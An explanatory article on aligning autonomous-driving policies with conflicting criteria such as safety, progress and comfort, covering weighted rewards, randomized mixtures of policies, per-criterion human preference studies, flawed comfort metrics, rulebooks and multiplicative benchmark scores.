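# Aligning a driving policy with several conflicting criteria

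## What a driving policy is asked to do, and why the demands conflict

A driving policy turns what a self-driving car senses into steering, acceleration and braking. In most current research, the policy is a neural network, which engineers train rather than writing its rules by hand. Aligning the policy means getting it to drive the way people want. They want the car to avoid collisions, arrive soon, ride smoothly and behave predictably, but a policy that improves on one of these criteria often gets worse on another.

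The usual response is to combine the criteria into one number and train the policy to maximize it. Another approach, rooted in 1950s game theory, keeps the criteria separate and aims for an acceptable result on each. If no single policy achieves that, the car chooses at random among several. It is not obvious that a random choice can produce acceptable results on every criterion when none of the policies does so alone, or that producing them on average is good enough.

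### How a car learns to drive

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs in which a single network takes in camera images, a navigation command and the vehicle's own state, and outputs a trajectory for the near future. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026), the trajectory is a list of waypoints, each with a position and a heading. A simple controller turns it into control actions, the car carries out only the first of them, and the network plans again from the next observation. A policy therefore has an output for every situation the car may meet, not just a plan for one trip. It is deterministic if it always gives the same output in the same situation.

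Training usually starts with imitation of recorded human driving, which has known weaknesses. Small errors accumulate because each one puts the car in a situation the recordings rarely cover. Closeness to the human path is also a poor measure of driving quality. Yang and colleagues point out that two trajectories can be equally far from the human one even though one is smooth and the other repeatedly brakes hard for no reason. Developers therefore add a second stage, with a training signal based on how good the driving was.

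The signal is often a score. In reinforcement learning, the car drives (mostly in simulation), a formula assigns a number called the reward at each step, and training changes the policy to increase the total. Some engineers instead use a cost, which is the reward with its sign flipped. The signal can also be a human judgment, typically a pairwise comparison in which a person looks at two policies' driving and picks the better one, either overall or on a single criterion such as smoothness. Developers can train the policy directly on these comparisons or first fit a reward formula to them.

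Traffic varies, so the same policy earns a different total on every trip. Developers judge it by its expected value, which is the average over all the trips it might make, with likelier trips counting for more. In the notation of Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*,

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t} R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}), \qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[G(\tau)]$$

where $\tau$ is one trip, $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and ending up in situation $s_{t+1}$, $G$ is the trip's total, and $J$ is the expected total of policy $\pi$.

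Policies with the same expected value can differ in important ways. Knox and colleagues imagine one policy that always stops exactly halfway to the destination, and another that completes half of its trips and never sets off on the rest. Both have the same expected progress, but the researchers would much rather have a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway.

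### One number for many wishes

People care about many aspects of driving. Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside the car. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts the terms in published formulas into safety, comfort, progress and traffic rules, and describes these objectives as partly in conflict. Yet standard training needs a single score to determine whether a change to the policy is an improvement. If a change makes the ride quicker but rougher, separate scores for speed and comfort don't show whether the policy improved overall.

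Linear weighting settles it: multiply each score by a fixed weight and add. The practice is current. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), which describes the training of driving policies inside a learned simulation of traffic, uses

$$r_t=\sum_i k_i\, r_i$$

with terms $r_i$ for progress, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, collisions, leaving the road and comfort. (Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would hit each other if both carried on as they are.) The progress term is the forward distance, capped at 5 in either direction and divided by 5. The off-road term is −1 for a severe excursion and 0 otherwise. The comfort term penalizes speed, acceleration, turning rate and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, for exceeding set thresholds. These quantities have no common unit until the weights $k_i$ supply one. Whoever picks the weights decides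 how many metres of progress make up for a hard jolt.

Rowe and colleagues train one policy under many sets of weights, which they redraw at random for each simulated car and also feed to the network as an input. The resulting policy can drive cautiously or aggressively depending on the weights it receives. This is useful, but it doesn't show which weights are right, and in practice people have mostly found theirs by trial and error. Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had arrived at their reward functions. All eight that explained their process had written down a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

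One possible way to resolve the conflict is to rank the criteria strictly, with safety first. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) starts from such a ranking but turns it into a weighted sum, with smaller weights for lower-ranked criteria. Comparable schemes often rank progress last, but this one ranks it higher because a policy that gains little from moving may learn to stay parked.

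### Overtaking a cyclist

The weights have to resolve conflicts like the one in *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a video of a Tesla under automated control. The car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road, where a double solid line forbids crossing into the other lane, and stays behind for a long time. In the paper's reconstruction, the cyclist rides at 13 km/h and the speed limit is 50 km/h.

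Staying behind the cyclist is legal and leaves a wide margin to oncoming traffic, but it is slow. In 24 seconds of following, the car covers about 87 metres, which would take a little over 6 seconds at the speed limit, so it loses about 18 seconds. Following is also less comfortable for both people. Based on earlier experiments, Suryana and colleagues assume that a cyclist becomes uneasy after about 10 seconds with a car close behind and that a driver grows impatient after about 15.

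Overtaking early wins the time back, but the car has to swing out and accelerate, which the passengers feel, and it spends a few seconds in the oncoming lane. In the road data that Suryana and colleagues cite, human drivers complete such passes with an average of 3.3 seconds to collision with the oncoming vehicle. The researchers' own scenario uses 8.5 seconds, which they call conservative. A policy that required 8.5 seconds would stay behind the bicycle through many gaps that people take. One that allowed 3.3 would save its passengers time but reduce the safety margin for them and the cyclist. Not everyone treats the law as decisive, either. In an earlier interview study, a clear majority of the experts recommended overtaking in spite of the line when the opposite lane was empty.

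### Telling a conflict from a mistake in measurement

A trained car may do something foolish simply because its reward function is badly designed. Knox and colleagues used nine published reward functions to compare a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway with one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. Presumably everyone concerned would prefer the parked car, so this failure involves no conflict between people's wishes, and the remedy is to fix the reward function.

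Other cases are less clear-cut, because at least part of the apparent conflict can come from poor measurement. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an obstacle blocking a car's way. The penalty for lost progress grows with every second of waiting until it outweighs the one-off penalty for a collision, so the policy with the best total drives into the obstacle. Different weights would help somewhat, but the researchers blame a safety term that registers nothing until impact. They added a penalty for the risk that builds up beforehand. In simulated intersections without traffic lights, collisions fell by 21% on average against the baseline formulas, and the cars also made more progress along their routes. Safety and progress could not have been squarely opposed there, since both improved.

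A conflict among criteria remains even when the measurements are right. Knowing the oncoming car's exact speed would make the pass safer to judge, but going early would still save time and going late would still leave more room. Knox and colleagues offer a check that helps separate such conflicts from errors in the formula, which is to compare the formula's ranking of two trips with a ranking that people agree on. If the rankings differ, the formula is wrong. But if people agree that one trip was quicker and the other safer, and still disagree about which was better, changing the formula won't resolve their disagreement.

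But the two problems can hide each other. If a formula has no term for passenger comfort, it shows no conflict between speed and comfort, and the policy that follows it gives a jerky ride. Adding the term corrects the measurement and reveals the conflict.

### A mixture that beats both of its parts

When criteria conflict, a developer can train and keep several base policies, each favouring different criteria. A mixture is a randomized policy that picks one of these base policies according to fixed probabilities and drives by it. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) defines a mixture so that the car draws once and then follows the policy it drew. Other designs draw again after each stretch of road. In both cases, the car follows one policy at a time and never blends their actions, since a blend of "pass the cyclist" and "stay behind" would leave it straddling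 the centre line.

For any quantity that can be averaged over trips, a mixture's average is the weighted average of its base policies' averages. If one base policy takes 10 minutes on a route and another takes 14, a car that chooses between them with equal probability takes 12 on average, even if no single trip does. Le and colleagues rely on this averaging for expected costs of every kind. A mixture therefore can't be quicker on average than its quickest base policy, or smoother than its smoothest. This might suggest that people could never like a mixture better than its best base policy either.

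*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021; first appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020) opens with an example of two driving policies, one aimed at comfort and the other at speed. Asked for an overall verdict, 60% of people prefer the comfort policy. But a majority prefers a half-and-half mixture of the two to each policy on its own.

The percentages are illustrative, and the conference version of *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) labels them as such. A referee had asked in the reviews on NeurIPS's page whether they were real data, and the researchers replied that they were not. The paper does report a similar pattern in its actual study, in which people compared simulated driving.

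The example is puzzling because of what simple averaging would predict. Suppose the mixture's share of wins were the average of its base policies' shares, weighted by the probabilities of drawing them. This is the linearity assumption. By convention a policy wins half the time against itself. The mixture's share against the comfort policy would then be

$$\tfrac12\cdot 0.5+\tfrac12\cdot 0.4=0.45,$$

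which is a defeat. Other probabilities do not help. If the car draws the comfort policy with probability $q$, the share is $0.5q+0.4(1-q)=0.4+0.1q$, and that reaches one half only at $q=1$, when nothing is left of the mixture. Whichever base policy people prefer, and by whatever margin, a mixture of the two could at best tie with it.

So a majority for the mixture over both base policies means that overall preferences do not average in this way. Bhatia and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the overall verdict rests on several criteria and that people mind a bad result on any of them. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the comfort policy wins 80% of comparisons with the speed policy on comfort and 20% on speed. If averaging holds for each criterion separately, the mixture wins 35% on comfort and 65% on speed against the comfort policy, and 65% on comfort and 35%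 on speed against the speed policy. Its worst score is 35%, while each base policy scores 20% against the other on its weaker criterion. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a car that does very badly on either criterion could reasonably choose the mixture, although it is the best at neither.

The mixture can only beat the comfort policy if people judge it as a whole, over several drives or over a drive that contains several draws. If each person compared one drive by a single policy drawn from the mixture with one drive by the comfort policy, the mixture's result would be the average of its policies' results, and it would lose. In the simulator that Bhatia and colleagues use, the car draws a policy again every 18 time steps, so a single recording can show both styles. If a car draws only once per trip, its rider gets either the comfort policy or the speed policy the whole way.

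Putting the idea to use takes several steps, and their order is hard to change. Developers first have to measure each criterion separately, because the overall verdicts alone (60% to 40%) don't show that a mixture might do well. Someone then has to state which combinations of scores are acceptable, which Bhatia and colleagues call the target set. Next, the developers check whether an available policy already meets it, because then there is no reason to use a mixture. If none does, they compute the probabilities for a mixture and, before any car uses them, decide which parts of the driving they are willing to leave to chance. They then test the result on people.

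## Measuring each criterion separately

Developers can measure a criterion by computing a physical quantity from the record of a drive, or by asking people to compare two policies. Travel time, braking and distance from the lane centre are easy to compute. Nobody has a good formula for how aggressive a car seems, so developers have to ask people. It is less clear which method suits comfort and collision risk, and the choice can change the result.

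### Physical costs

Le and colleagues trained a simulated racing car with three penalties. The car receives a small penalty at each time step, which discourages slow driving, and a penalty of 1 for each action that includes braking, as a rough measure of an uneven ride. The third penalty is the car's distance from the lane centre at each step. These penalties conflict because a fast car cuts corners and brakes often for the bends.

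A computer can calculate such costs for thousands of simulated trips. This matters most for rare events such as collisions, which a person watching a few short clips may never see. But the formula has to track what people care about, and a braking count does so only loosely, since a light touch of the brake costs as much as an emergency stop. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for simulated driving, has a finer measure of comfort. It counts up to three violations per time step: acceleration along the road above 3 m/s², sideways acceleration above 3 m/s², and jerk above 5 m/s³ in either direction. With $V$ violations in $T$ steps, the score is

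$$S=1-\frac{V}{3T}.$$

Dividing by time has a side effect. A car standing still adds steps without violations, so its comfort score rises while it waits.

Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, measured how badly this can distort a comparison on Bench2Drive, a widely used simulator benchmark. Bench2Drive cuts each drive into one-second segments and reports the share that stay within set limits on acceleration, jerk and turning. Across eight driving models, this comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary, and the models that got stuck most often ranked as the most comfortable. Programming errors distorted the scores further. For instance, the code assumed 10 readings per second when the simulator logs 20, which doubled the computed jerk, so moving cars failed limits that a human driver would pass. Correcting the errors didn't solve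 the problem, because a stationary car still passed every check. When the researchers scored comfort per metre driven instead, the correlation fell to 0.06.

The correction also changed which criteria seemed to conflict. Under the old metric, models that drove better appeared to give a much less comfortable ride. With the corrected metric, the researchers could no longer detect this trade-off among models driving at the same speed. They concluded that comfort conflicts with driving fast rather than with driving well.

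A correctly computed score can still ignore context. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a common driving score that includes lane keeping and progress. A car fails on lane keeping if it stays more than 0.5 metres from the lane centre for more than 2 seconds. Progress is the distance the car covers divided by the distance a reference planner would cover, capped at 1. Trained human drivers averaged only 0.87 to 0.90 on lane keeping and 0.87 to 0.88 on progress. In many of the low-scoring scenes, they had sensibly moved over to get past something or slowed down out of caution.

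One of the researchers then compared human paths with alternatives from a fixed library. In 663 pairs where one path stayed in its lane and the other made more progress, this annotator chose the human path 92% of the time, whether the human path or the alternative left the lane. In another 503 pairs, where the alternative made more progress, the annotator still chose the slower human path 60% of the time. These are one person's judgments of deliberately difficult scenes, so they don't show how often the formula goes wrong in ordinary traffic, but they make it hard to believe that more progress is always better.

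### Asking people about one criterion at a time

A person comparing two drives can take the stopped vehicle or the nervous cyclist into account without anyone writing a formula for it. But people disagree about which drive is better. *ScenicRules* (2026), another driving benchmark, cites a median agreement of roughly 84% between individual annotators and the group's aggregate preference. A comparison therefore gives the share of people who favour one policy, which depends on whom the developers ask.

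How well human judgments measure a criterion depends partly on what people can perceive. Song and colleagues left comfort out of their analysis partly because people can't judge it reliably by looking at a trajectory. To measure comfort, developers need either passengers in a moving car or a physical measure that they have checked against what passengers report.

The simplest question is which of two drives a person prefers overall. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked only this question. They assumed that each person scores a drive as a weighted sum of four physical features (lane position, speed, heading and distance to other vehicles), and they used the answers to infer the weights. If someone prefers drive 1 to drive 2, weights that would give drive 2 the higher score become less likely. Ten people answered 150 questions each,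 and about 70 were enough to produce sensible steering at a fixed speed. The method also captured individual differences, such as one participant's preference for a collision over leaving the road and another's treatment of some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed.

This approach is efficient if people judge driving by a weighted sum. But someone who rejects any car that does very badly on either comfort or speed isn't adding up weighted scores, and a method that assumes a sum will still fit weights to that person's answers.

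Bhatia and colleagues therefore ask about each criterion separately, partly because overall verdicts can hide a promising mixture and partly because they expect people to answer narrower questions better. They cite psychological research suggesting that people fall back on simple rules of thumb when a question is complicated, so a person asked for an overall verdict might just pick the faster car. Separate questions don't remove this problem entirely. One of the paper's referees thought the questions were still complicated and suspected that this was why the study was small.

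### The first phase of the driving study

The study used a simple top-down driving simulator with three worlds. An empty stretch of road lasted 20 time steps, while a course of traffic cones and a road with other cars lasted 80 each. The other cars kept to their lanes and drove at different speeds.

To build the base policies, Bhatia and colleagues wrote five reward functions, each a weighted sum of features from a list of nine. The features cover distance travelled, speed, distance from the lane centres, closeness to obstacles (with two detectors, one of them for shorter range), speeding, overtaking, leaving the road, and accelerating near obstacles. Each policy plans six steps ahead to maximize its own reward function. The weights give the policies quite different characters:

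| Policy | What the researchers designed it to do |
|---|---|
| A | Keep to the right-most lane and move forward slowly |
| B | Keep to the left-most lane and go as fast as possible |
| C | Drive conservatively and avoid collisions |
| D | Steer towards other cars and obstacles |
| E | Prefer the centre lane and get ahead of other cars when it can |

The researchers recruited 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each of them compare all ten pairs of policies. For each pair, participants watched six short animations, three per policy, and then answered questions about five criteria:

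- C1: which policy behaves less aggressively;
- C2: which is more predictable;
- C3: which would get you to your destination the quickest;
- C4: which is more conservative in its driving approach;
- C5: which has a lower risk of collision with another car or an obstacle.

In a sixth question, participants chose which policy they would want for their own ride. They also had to explain their choices and rate the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5. The researchers shuffled the order of the pairs and of the policies within each pair.

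The questions were worded so that winning would always be good, which is why C1 asks about less aggression rather than more. Winning is less obviously good for C4, because some riders may find a conservative car too timid.

The results form one table per criterion. Each entry is the share of people who chose the policy in the row over the policy in the column. For quickness, the shares were:

| Quickness | over A | over B | over C | over D | over E |
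|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50% | 16% | 25% | 32% | 30% |
| Policy B | 84% | 50% | 89% | 82% | 68% |
| Policy C | 75% | 11% | 50% | 73% | 61% |
| Policy D | 68% | 18% | 27% | 50% | 41% |
| Policy E | 70% | 32% | 39% | 59% | 50% |

For collision risk, where a higher share means that more people thought the row's policy safer, they were:

| Lower collision risk | over A | over B | over C | over D | over E |
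|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 50% | 52% | 41% | 50% | 43% |
| Policy B | 48% | 50% | 32% | 55% | 55% |
| Policy C | 59% | 68% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| Policy D | 50% | 45% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Policy E | 57% | 45% | 43% | 50% | 50% |

In the quickness table, the entry in row B, column C shows that 89% of people thought Policy B would arrive before Policy C. The same entry in the collision table shows that only 32% thought B was the safer of the two. The entries in row C, column B give the shares who chose C, 11% for quickness and 68% for safety. The diagonal is 50% by convention.

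The researchers designed Policy D to steer towards obstacles, yet 45% to 50% of people rated it safer than the policy they compared it with. Perhaps D wasn't very dangerous in these short runs, or perhaps viewers couldn't see the danger from above. Measuring D's distance to obstacles in the same runs would help to show which. Either way, these percentages reflect how risky each policy looked, so they are a poor substitute for counting collisions over many simulated trips.

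### The preference tensor and the linearity assumption

Stacking the five tables produces a block of numbers with three indices: the policy, its rival and the criterion. Bhatia and colleagues call it the preference tensor. Its entry $p(i_1,i_2;j)$ is the probability that a person prefers policy $i_1$ to policy $i_2$ on criterion $j$, and the tables contain estimates of these probabilities. With $d$ policies and $k$ criteria it has $d^2k$ entries, or 125 in the study. Only 50 of them need measuring (ten pairs on five criteria), because the diagonal is fixed and

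$$p(i_2,i_1;j)=1-p(i_1,i_2;j).$$

The score vector for a pair of policies lists the pair's entries on every criterion. For Policy B against Policy C, it is (0.30, 0.30, 0.89, 0.32, 0.32), with the shares written as decimals in the order C1 to C5.

The tensor covers only the base policies. To predict how a mixture would do without showing it to anyone, the researchers assume linearity on each criterion:

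$$p(\pi_1,\pi_2;j)=\sum_{i_1}\sum_{i_2}\pi_1(i_1)\,\pi_2(i_2)\,p(i_1,i_2;j),$$

where $\pi_1(i_1)$ is the probability with which mixture $\pi_1$ draws base policy $i_1$, and likewise for $\pi_2$. A half-and-half mixture of B and C would then score $\tfrac12\cdot0.89+\tfrac12\cdot0.50=0.695$ against C on quickness, and $\tfrac12\cdot0.32+\tfrac12\cdot0.50=0.41$ on collision risk. The assumption doesn't extend to overall preferences.

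How well the assumption holds depends on the measurement. If the car keeps one policy for the whole trip, expected physical costs average exactly. If it draws a new policy during the trip, they average only approximately, because each policy starts from a situation that another one created. For example, switching from a fast policy to a slow one may itself cause hard braking.

With human comparisons, linearity is doubtful when the policy changes several times during a drive, because it then depends on how people judge what they see. It is fairly plausible for quickness, since a car that drives fast half the time will usually look moderately quick. It is much less plausible for predictability. A car that switches at random between two easily predicted policies may be harder to predict than either, in which case the formula overstates the mixture's score.

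### How many answers are enough

An entry based on $m$ answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, which is the typical distance between the measured share and the share in the whole population. With 50 answers and an even split, that is about 0.07. The number of usable answers seems to have been slightly lower, because 50 answers could only produce even percentages and the published tables include entries like 25% and 41%. With 44 answers per pair, which would fit every entry for the base policies, the standard error would be about 0.075.

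By this measure, the study provides much more information about quickness than about collision risk. Eight of the ten quickness comparisons are more than two standard errors from an even split, but only one collision-risk comparison is, the one between C and B.

Errors in the entries carry over to any mixture computed from them. Bhatia and colleagues measure a mixture's distance from the target set against the rival that makes that distance largest. The computed mixture's error is its distance minus that of the best possible mixture. If distance is the largest shortfall on any one criterion, an error of 0.1 means that the computed mixture's worst shortfall is 10 percentage points larger than the best mixture's.

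They prove that if no entry in the tensor is off by more than some amount, then the error is at most twice that amount. The rest is a matter of how thinly the answers are spread. With $n$ answers divided evenly, each entry gets a number proportional to $n/(d^2k)$, and the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers behind it. The result is

$$\text{error}\;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{d^2k}{n}\,\log\frac{c\,d\,k}{\delta}}$$

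with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $c$ is a fixed constant.

For five policies and five criteria, $d^2k$ is 125. Leaving aside the constant and the logarithm, an error of 0.1 requires $125/0.1^2=12{,}500$ answers. The study collected about $50\times10\times5=2{,}500$ answers on the five criteria, which corresponds to an error of about 0.22. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. A sixth criterion would raise the requirement by 20%, but a sixth policy would raise it by 44%, because each new policy has to be compared with all the others.

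In the worst case, a better method wouldn't need many fewer answers. Bhatia and colleagues prove that for some preferences every method has an error of at least a constant times $\sqrt{d^2k/n}$, which matches the upper bound except for the logarithm. They prove this for a target set that requires at least half the votes on every criterion, and only when $n$ is at least a constant times $d^4k$. For the study, $d^4k$ is 3,125, which is more than the number of answers it collected. They have a similar result for other target sets with flat sides, but only when $n$ is large enough. Particular preferences may also be much easier to learn than the worst ones, so 12,500 answers is only a rough figure.

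The theory also assumes that each answer concerns a pair and a criterion picked independently and uniformly at random. A referee of the paper by Bhatia and colleagues objected that it didn't justify this assumption. The researchers replied that any sampling scheme that covers every entry would work, though the error would be larger if some entries came up rarely. In the study, each participant answered every question, so coverage was even. But one person's answers are probably related, so 2,500 answers from 50 people carry less information than 2,500 from different people.

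### When criteria overlap

Another referee of the paper by Bhatia and colleagues complained that the five criteria seemed "quite correlated", for example less aggression and less collision risk. The referee also thought that quickness and conservativeness looked like opposites, and would have found a more varied set more convincing, such as the size, colour, power and energy consumption of a car someone might buy.

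The tables partly support the complaint. "Less aggressive" and "more conservative" are nearly the same criterion in this data. In nine of the ten pairs, the two shares differ by at most 0.07, or about one standard error. Collision risk is more distinct, since only 25% of people found B less aggressive than E, but 55% thought B less likely to collide.

When referees questioned the study's scope, the researchers replied that it was small but already captured a wide variety of behaviour. They pointed to a cycle in the answers on conservativeness, where most people rated C above A (0.55), A above D (0.57) and D above C (0.52). Each share is within one standard error of an even split, so the cycle may be due to chance. The researchers did not address the overlap.

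Overlap between criteria does the most harm when the scores are added up. With equal weights on all five criteria, the three about caution (C1, C4 and C5) receive 60% of the total weight and quickness gets 20%. Policy B then scores 0.43 against Policy C, a clear loss. If we average the three caution scores into one and weight it equally with predictability and quickness, B scores 0.50, which is a tie. The driving is the same in both calculations, but the second counts caution once instead of three times. Comfort formulas have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a sudden stop can exceed the limits on both acceleration and jerk and so count twice.

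Separate minimum scores are less sensitive to this. If two criteria measure exactly the same thing, requiring at least 0.30 on both is no stricter than requiring it on one, except that measurement noise adds a second chance of failing. A policy with a true share of 0.35 has about a 19% chance of falling below 0.30 in a sample of 50 people. If it has to pass twice, with independent errors, the chance of failing at least once rises to 34%. The real figure is probably in between, because the same people answer both questions. A redundant criterion can therefore lead developers to reject an acceptable policy. The simplest remedy is to merge the two questions before setting any minimum.

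## Stating which combinations of scores are acceptable

Once developers have scored a policy on each criterion, someone has to decide which combinations of scores are acceptable. The main methods differ in how much they let a policy's score drop on one criterion in return for gains on another.

### A weighted total

Linear weighting becomes a standard of acceptability once the designer adds a pass mark $c$:

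$$\sum_j w_j z_j \ge c,$$

where $z_j$ is the share of comparisons a policy wins on criterion $j$ and the weights $w_j$ add up to one. A natural pass mark is one half.

Suppose comfort and speed have equal weight. A policy that wins 95% of comparisons on speed and 10% on comfort totals 0.525 and passes, while one that wins 49% on both fails. This is the typical failure of weighted totals, in which a large surplus on one criterion makes up for a terrible result on another. Raising the weight on comfort to 0.7 would reject the first policy, but it would also reject one that wins 40% on comfort and 70% on speed (a total of 0.49), which many riders might find acceptable.

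### A minimum on each criterion

The designer can instead set a separate minimum $b_j$ for each criterion and require $z_j \ge b_j$ for every one. With a minimum of 30% on both comfort and speed, the policy at 10% comfort fails and the one at 49% on both passes.

Minimum scores cause problems near the cutoff. A policy with 29% on comfort and 95% on speed fails, while one with 30% on both passes, although it is barely more comfortable and much slower. Minimums also don't rank the policies that pass.

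If the scores are shares of wins, the minimums can't be very high. A policy ties with a copy of itself, so if the rivals include a copy, no policy can be sure of scoring more than 50% against every rival. Shares of wins are also relative, so a policy could win 60% of comparisons on collision risk and still be dangerous if its rivals are worse. Developers who want an absolute standard need to limit something physical, such as collisions per thousand trips.

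### A strict order of priority

Another option is to rank the criteria and let higher ones override lower ones. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy did this. A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking, which may be incomplete. Each rule is a function that scores how badly the car violates it in a possible course of events, with zero for full compliance. For a 45 km/h speed limit, the score could be the time the car spends above 45 km/h. The researchers prefer this to a yes-or-no rule because a car that has to break the limit should break it as little as possible.

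One course of events $x$ is at least as good as another, $y$, if every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ is outranked by some rule that $x$ violates less:

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x)>r(y), \text{ there is a higher-ranked } r' \text{ with } r'(x)<r'(y).$$

If the rules are ranked in a single order, this works like alphabetical order. The highest rule determines the result, and the next one matters only if there is a tie.

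Censi and colleagues give an example in which an obstacle partly blocks the lane and the car has four possible paths:

| Path | Stuck behind the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| b | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| c | no | yes | no | second longest |
| d | no | yes | no | longest |

Getting past the obstacle is the top rule, and path length is the bottom one. The order from best to worst is c, d, b, a if clearance ranks above lane keeping, and b, c, d, a if lane keeping ranks above clearance. If the designer leaves these two rules unranked, a is still the worst path and c still beats d, but b cannot be compared with c or d. The researchers regard this as a strength because the rulebook leaves undecided priorities open.

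In a second example, the ranking changes which vehicle the car hits. In a planning test, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for it to stop. With a single rule that minimizes impact speed in any collision, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake, and hits the vehicle there. When avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed but without being at fault.

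A strict order typically fails because no gain on a lower rule can outweigh even a small loss on a higher one. If the rule against crossing a solid line ranks above progress, the car behind the cyclist will stay there for an hour if the road is long enough. If progress ranks higher, the car will cross the line to save one second. When the rules measure continuous quantities, exact ties are rare, so the lower rules hardly ever affect the choice.

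Censi and colleagues partly avoid this by putting thresholds inside the rules. Their clearance rule has the violation

$$\max(0,\; C_0-l),$$

where $l$ is the gap to the obstacle and $C_0$ is the gap that counts as sufficient. All paths with a gap of at least $C_0$ tie, and the next rule can choose among them. Rules of equal rank can also be added together with weights. In a test with a lane change near an intersection, the researchers combined a penalty for changing lanes late with a penalty for turning, and the planned path depended on the weight they gave to turning. So a working rulebook is likely to need some thresholds and weights as well.

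According to the paper, nuTonomy's production code used about 15 rules, and covering all of the traffic law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take roughly 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) later used the same definition to rank a vehicle's trajectories.

### Scores that multiply

A product score treats some criteria as gates and lets the rest trade off against each other. The best-known example in driving comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that gives a planner recorded sensor data from real traffic and scores the four-second trajectory it produces. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, set out the score for the benchmark's second version, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). With their weights filled in, it is

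$$\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}.$$

The four gates are no at-fault collision (NC), staying in the drivable area (DAC), driving in the right direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). Each is 1 for compliance and 0 for a clear violation, and NC and DDC can also be ½. In the fraction, progress (EP) can take any value from 0 to 1. The other terms are pass-or-fail checks on time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK), comfort including the motion just before the plan (HC), and consistency between successive plans (EC), which the benchmark calls extended comfort.

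The weights determine which trades are possible. If everything else is perfect, failing one comfort check lowers the score by 2/16, or 0.125, as does cutting progress from 1 to 0.6. Failing the time-to-collision check lowers it by 5/16, the same as making no progress at all. *Driving on Registers* (2026) says that the terms inside the fraction "allow compromise" and the gates do not. Running a red light, for example, makes the whole score zero, regardless of comfort or progress.

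The benchmark's rankings from March 2026 show both effects. The top planner, PDM-Closed, which gets exact map and traffic data instead of camera images, scored 56.6 out of 100. It had full marks for progress but passed the extended comfort check in only 36% of the initial scenes. A baseline that holds its speed scored 97% on the other comfort check and 78% on progress in those scenes. But it stayed on the drivable area in only 43% of them, and its total score was 11.4.

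Adding criteria can change the trades even if nobody touches the weights. The first version of the score, as *PlanWAM* (2026) gives it, was

$$\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12},$$

where C is a single comfort check. Progress has a weight of 5 in both versions, but its share of the fraction fell from 42% to 31% when the second version added more checks. Researchers still report both scores, for instance in *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026).

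The gates can be too strict, since a sensible driver sometimes enters the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. Cao and colleagues therefore ignore a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it in the same scene. They acknowledge that this could hide real failures, because human drivers aren't always safe. Song and colleagues found that trained human drivers average only 0.90 to 0.92 on the score without this filter.

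A product of scores typically fails when a gate reaches zero, because all outcomes with a zero gate get the same score. A car that rolls through a red light on an empty road and a car that drives off the road into a crowd both score zero. When a planner has only bad options, such a score can't guide its choice, whereas a rulebook would still rank the least bad option first.

Averaging over scenes also weakens the gates. *PlanWAM* explains that the benchmark scores each scene and then averages the scores. Good driving in one scene can therefore compensate for a violation in another, though not for one in the same scene. For example, a planner that scores 1 in 95 out of 100 scenes and 0 in the other five, where it runs a red light, averages 0.95. It beats a planner that never breaks a rule and scores 0.94 in every scene.

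Cao and colleagues chose multiplication because most components are pass-or-fail and failures should compound. The benchmark also multiplies a planner's score on the recorded scene by its average score on artificial follow-up scenes. Across 83 planners, this product tracked the results of a full interactive simulation better than an average did. That supports multiplication as a way to predict another benchmark's score, but it is little evidence of which trade-offs people would accept.

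### Target sets

Bhatia and colleagues take a more general approach, in which the designer specifies the whole set of acceptable score vectors. They require that if a score vector is acceptable, any vector at least as good on every criterion is acceptable too. For most of their results, they also require the set to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two acceptable vectors is acceptable.

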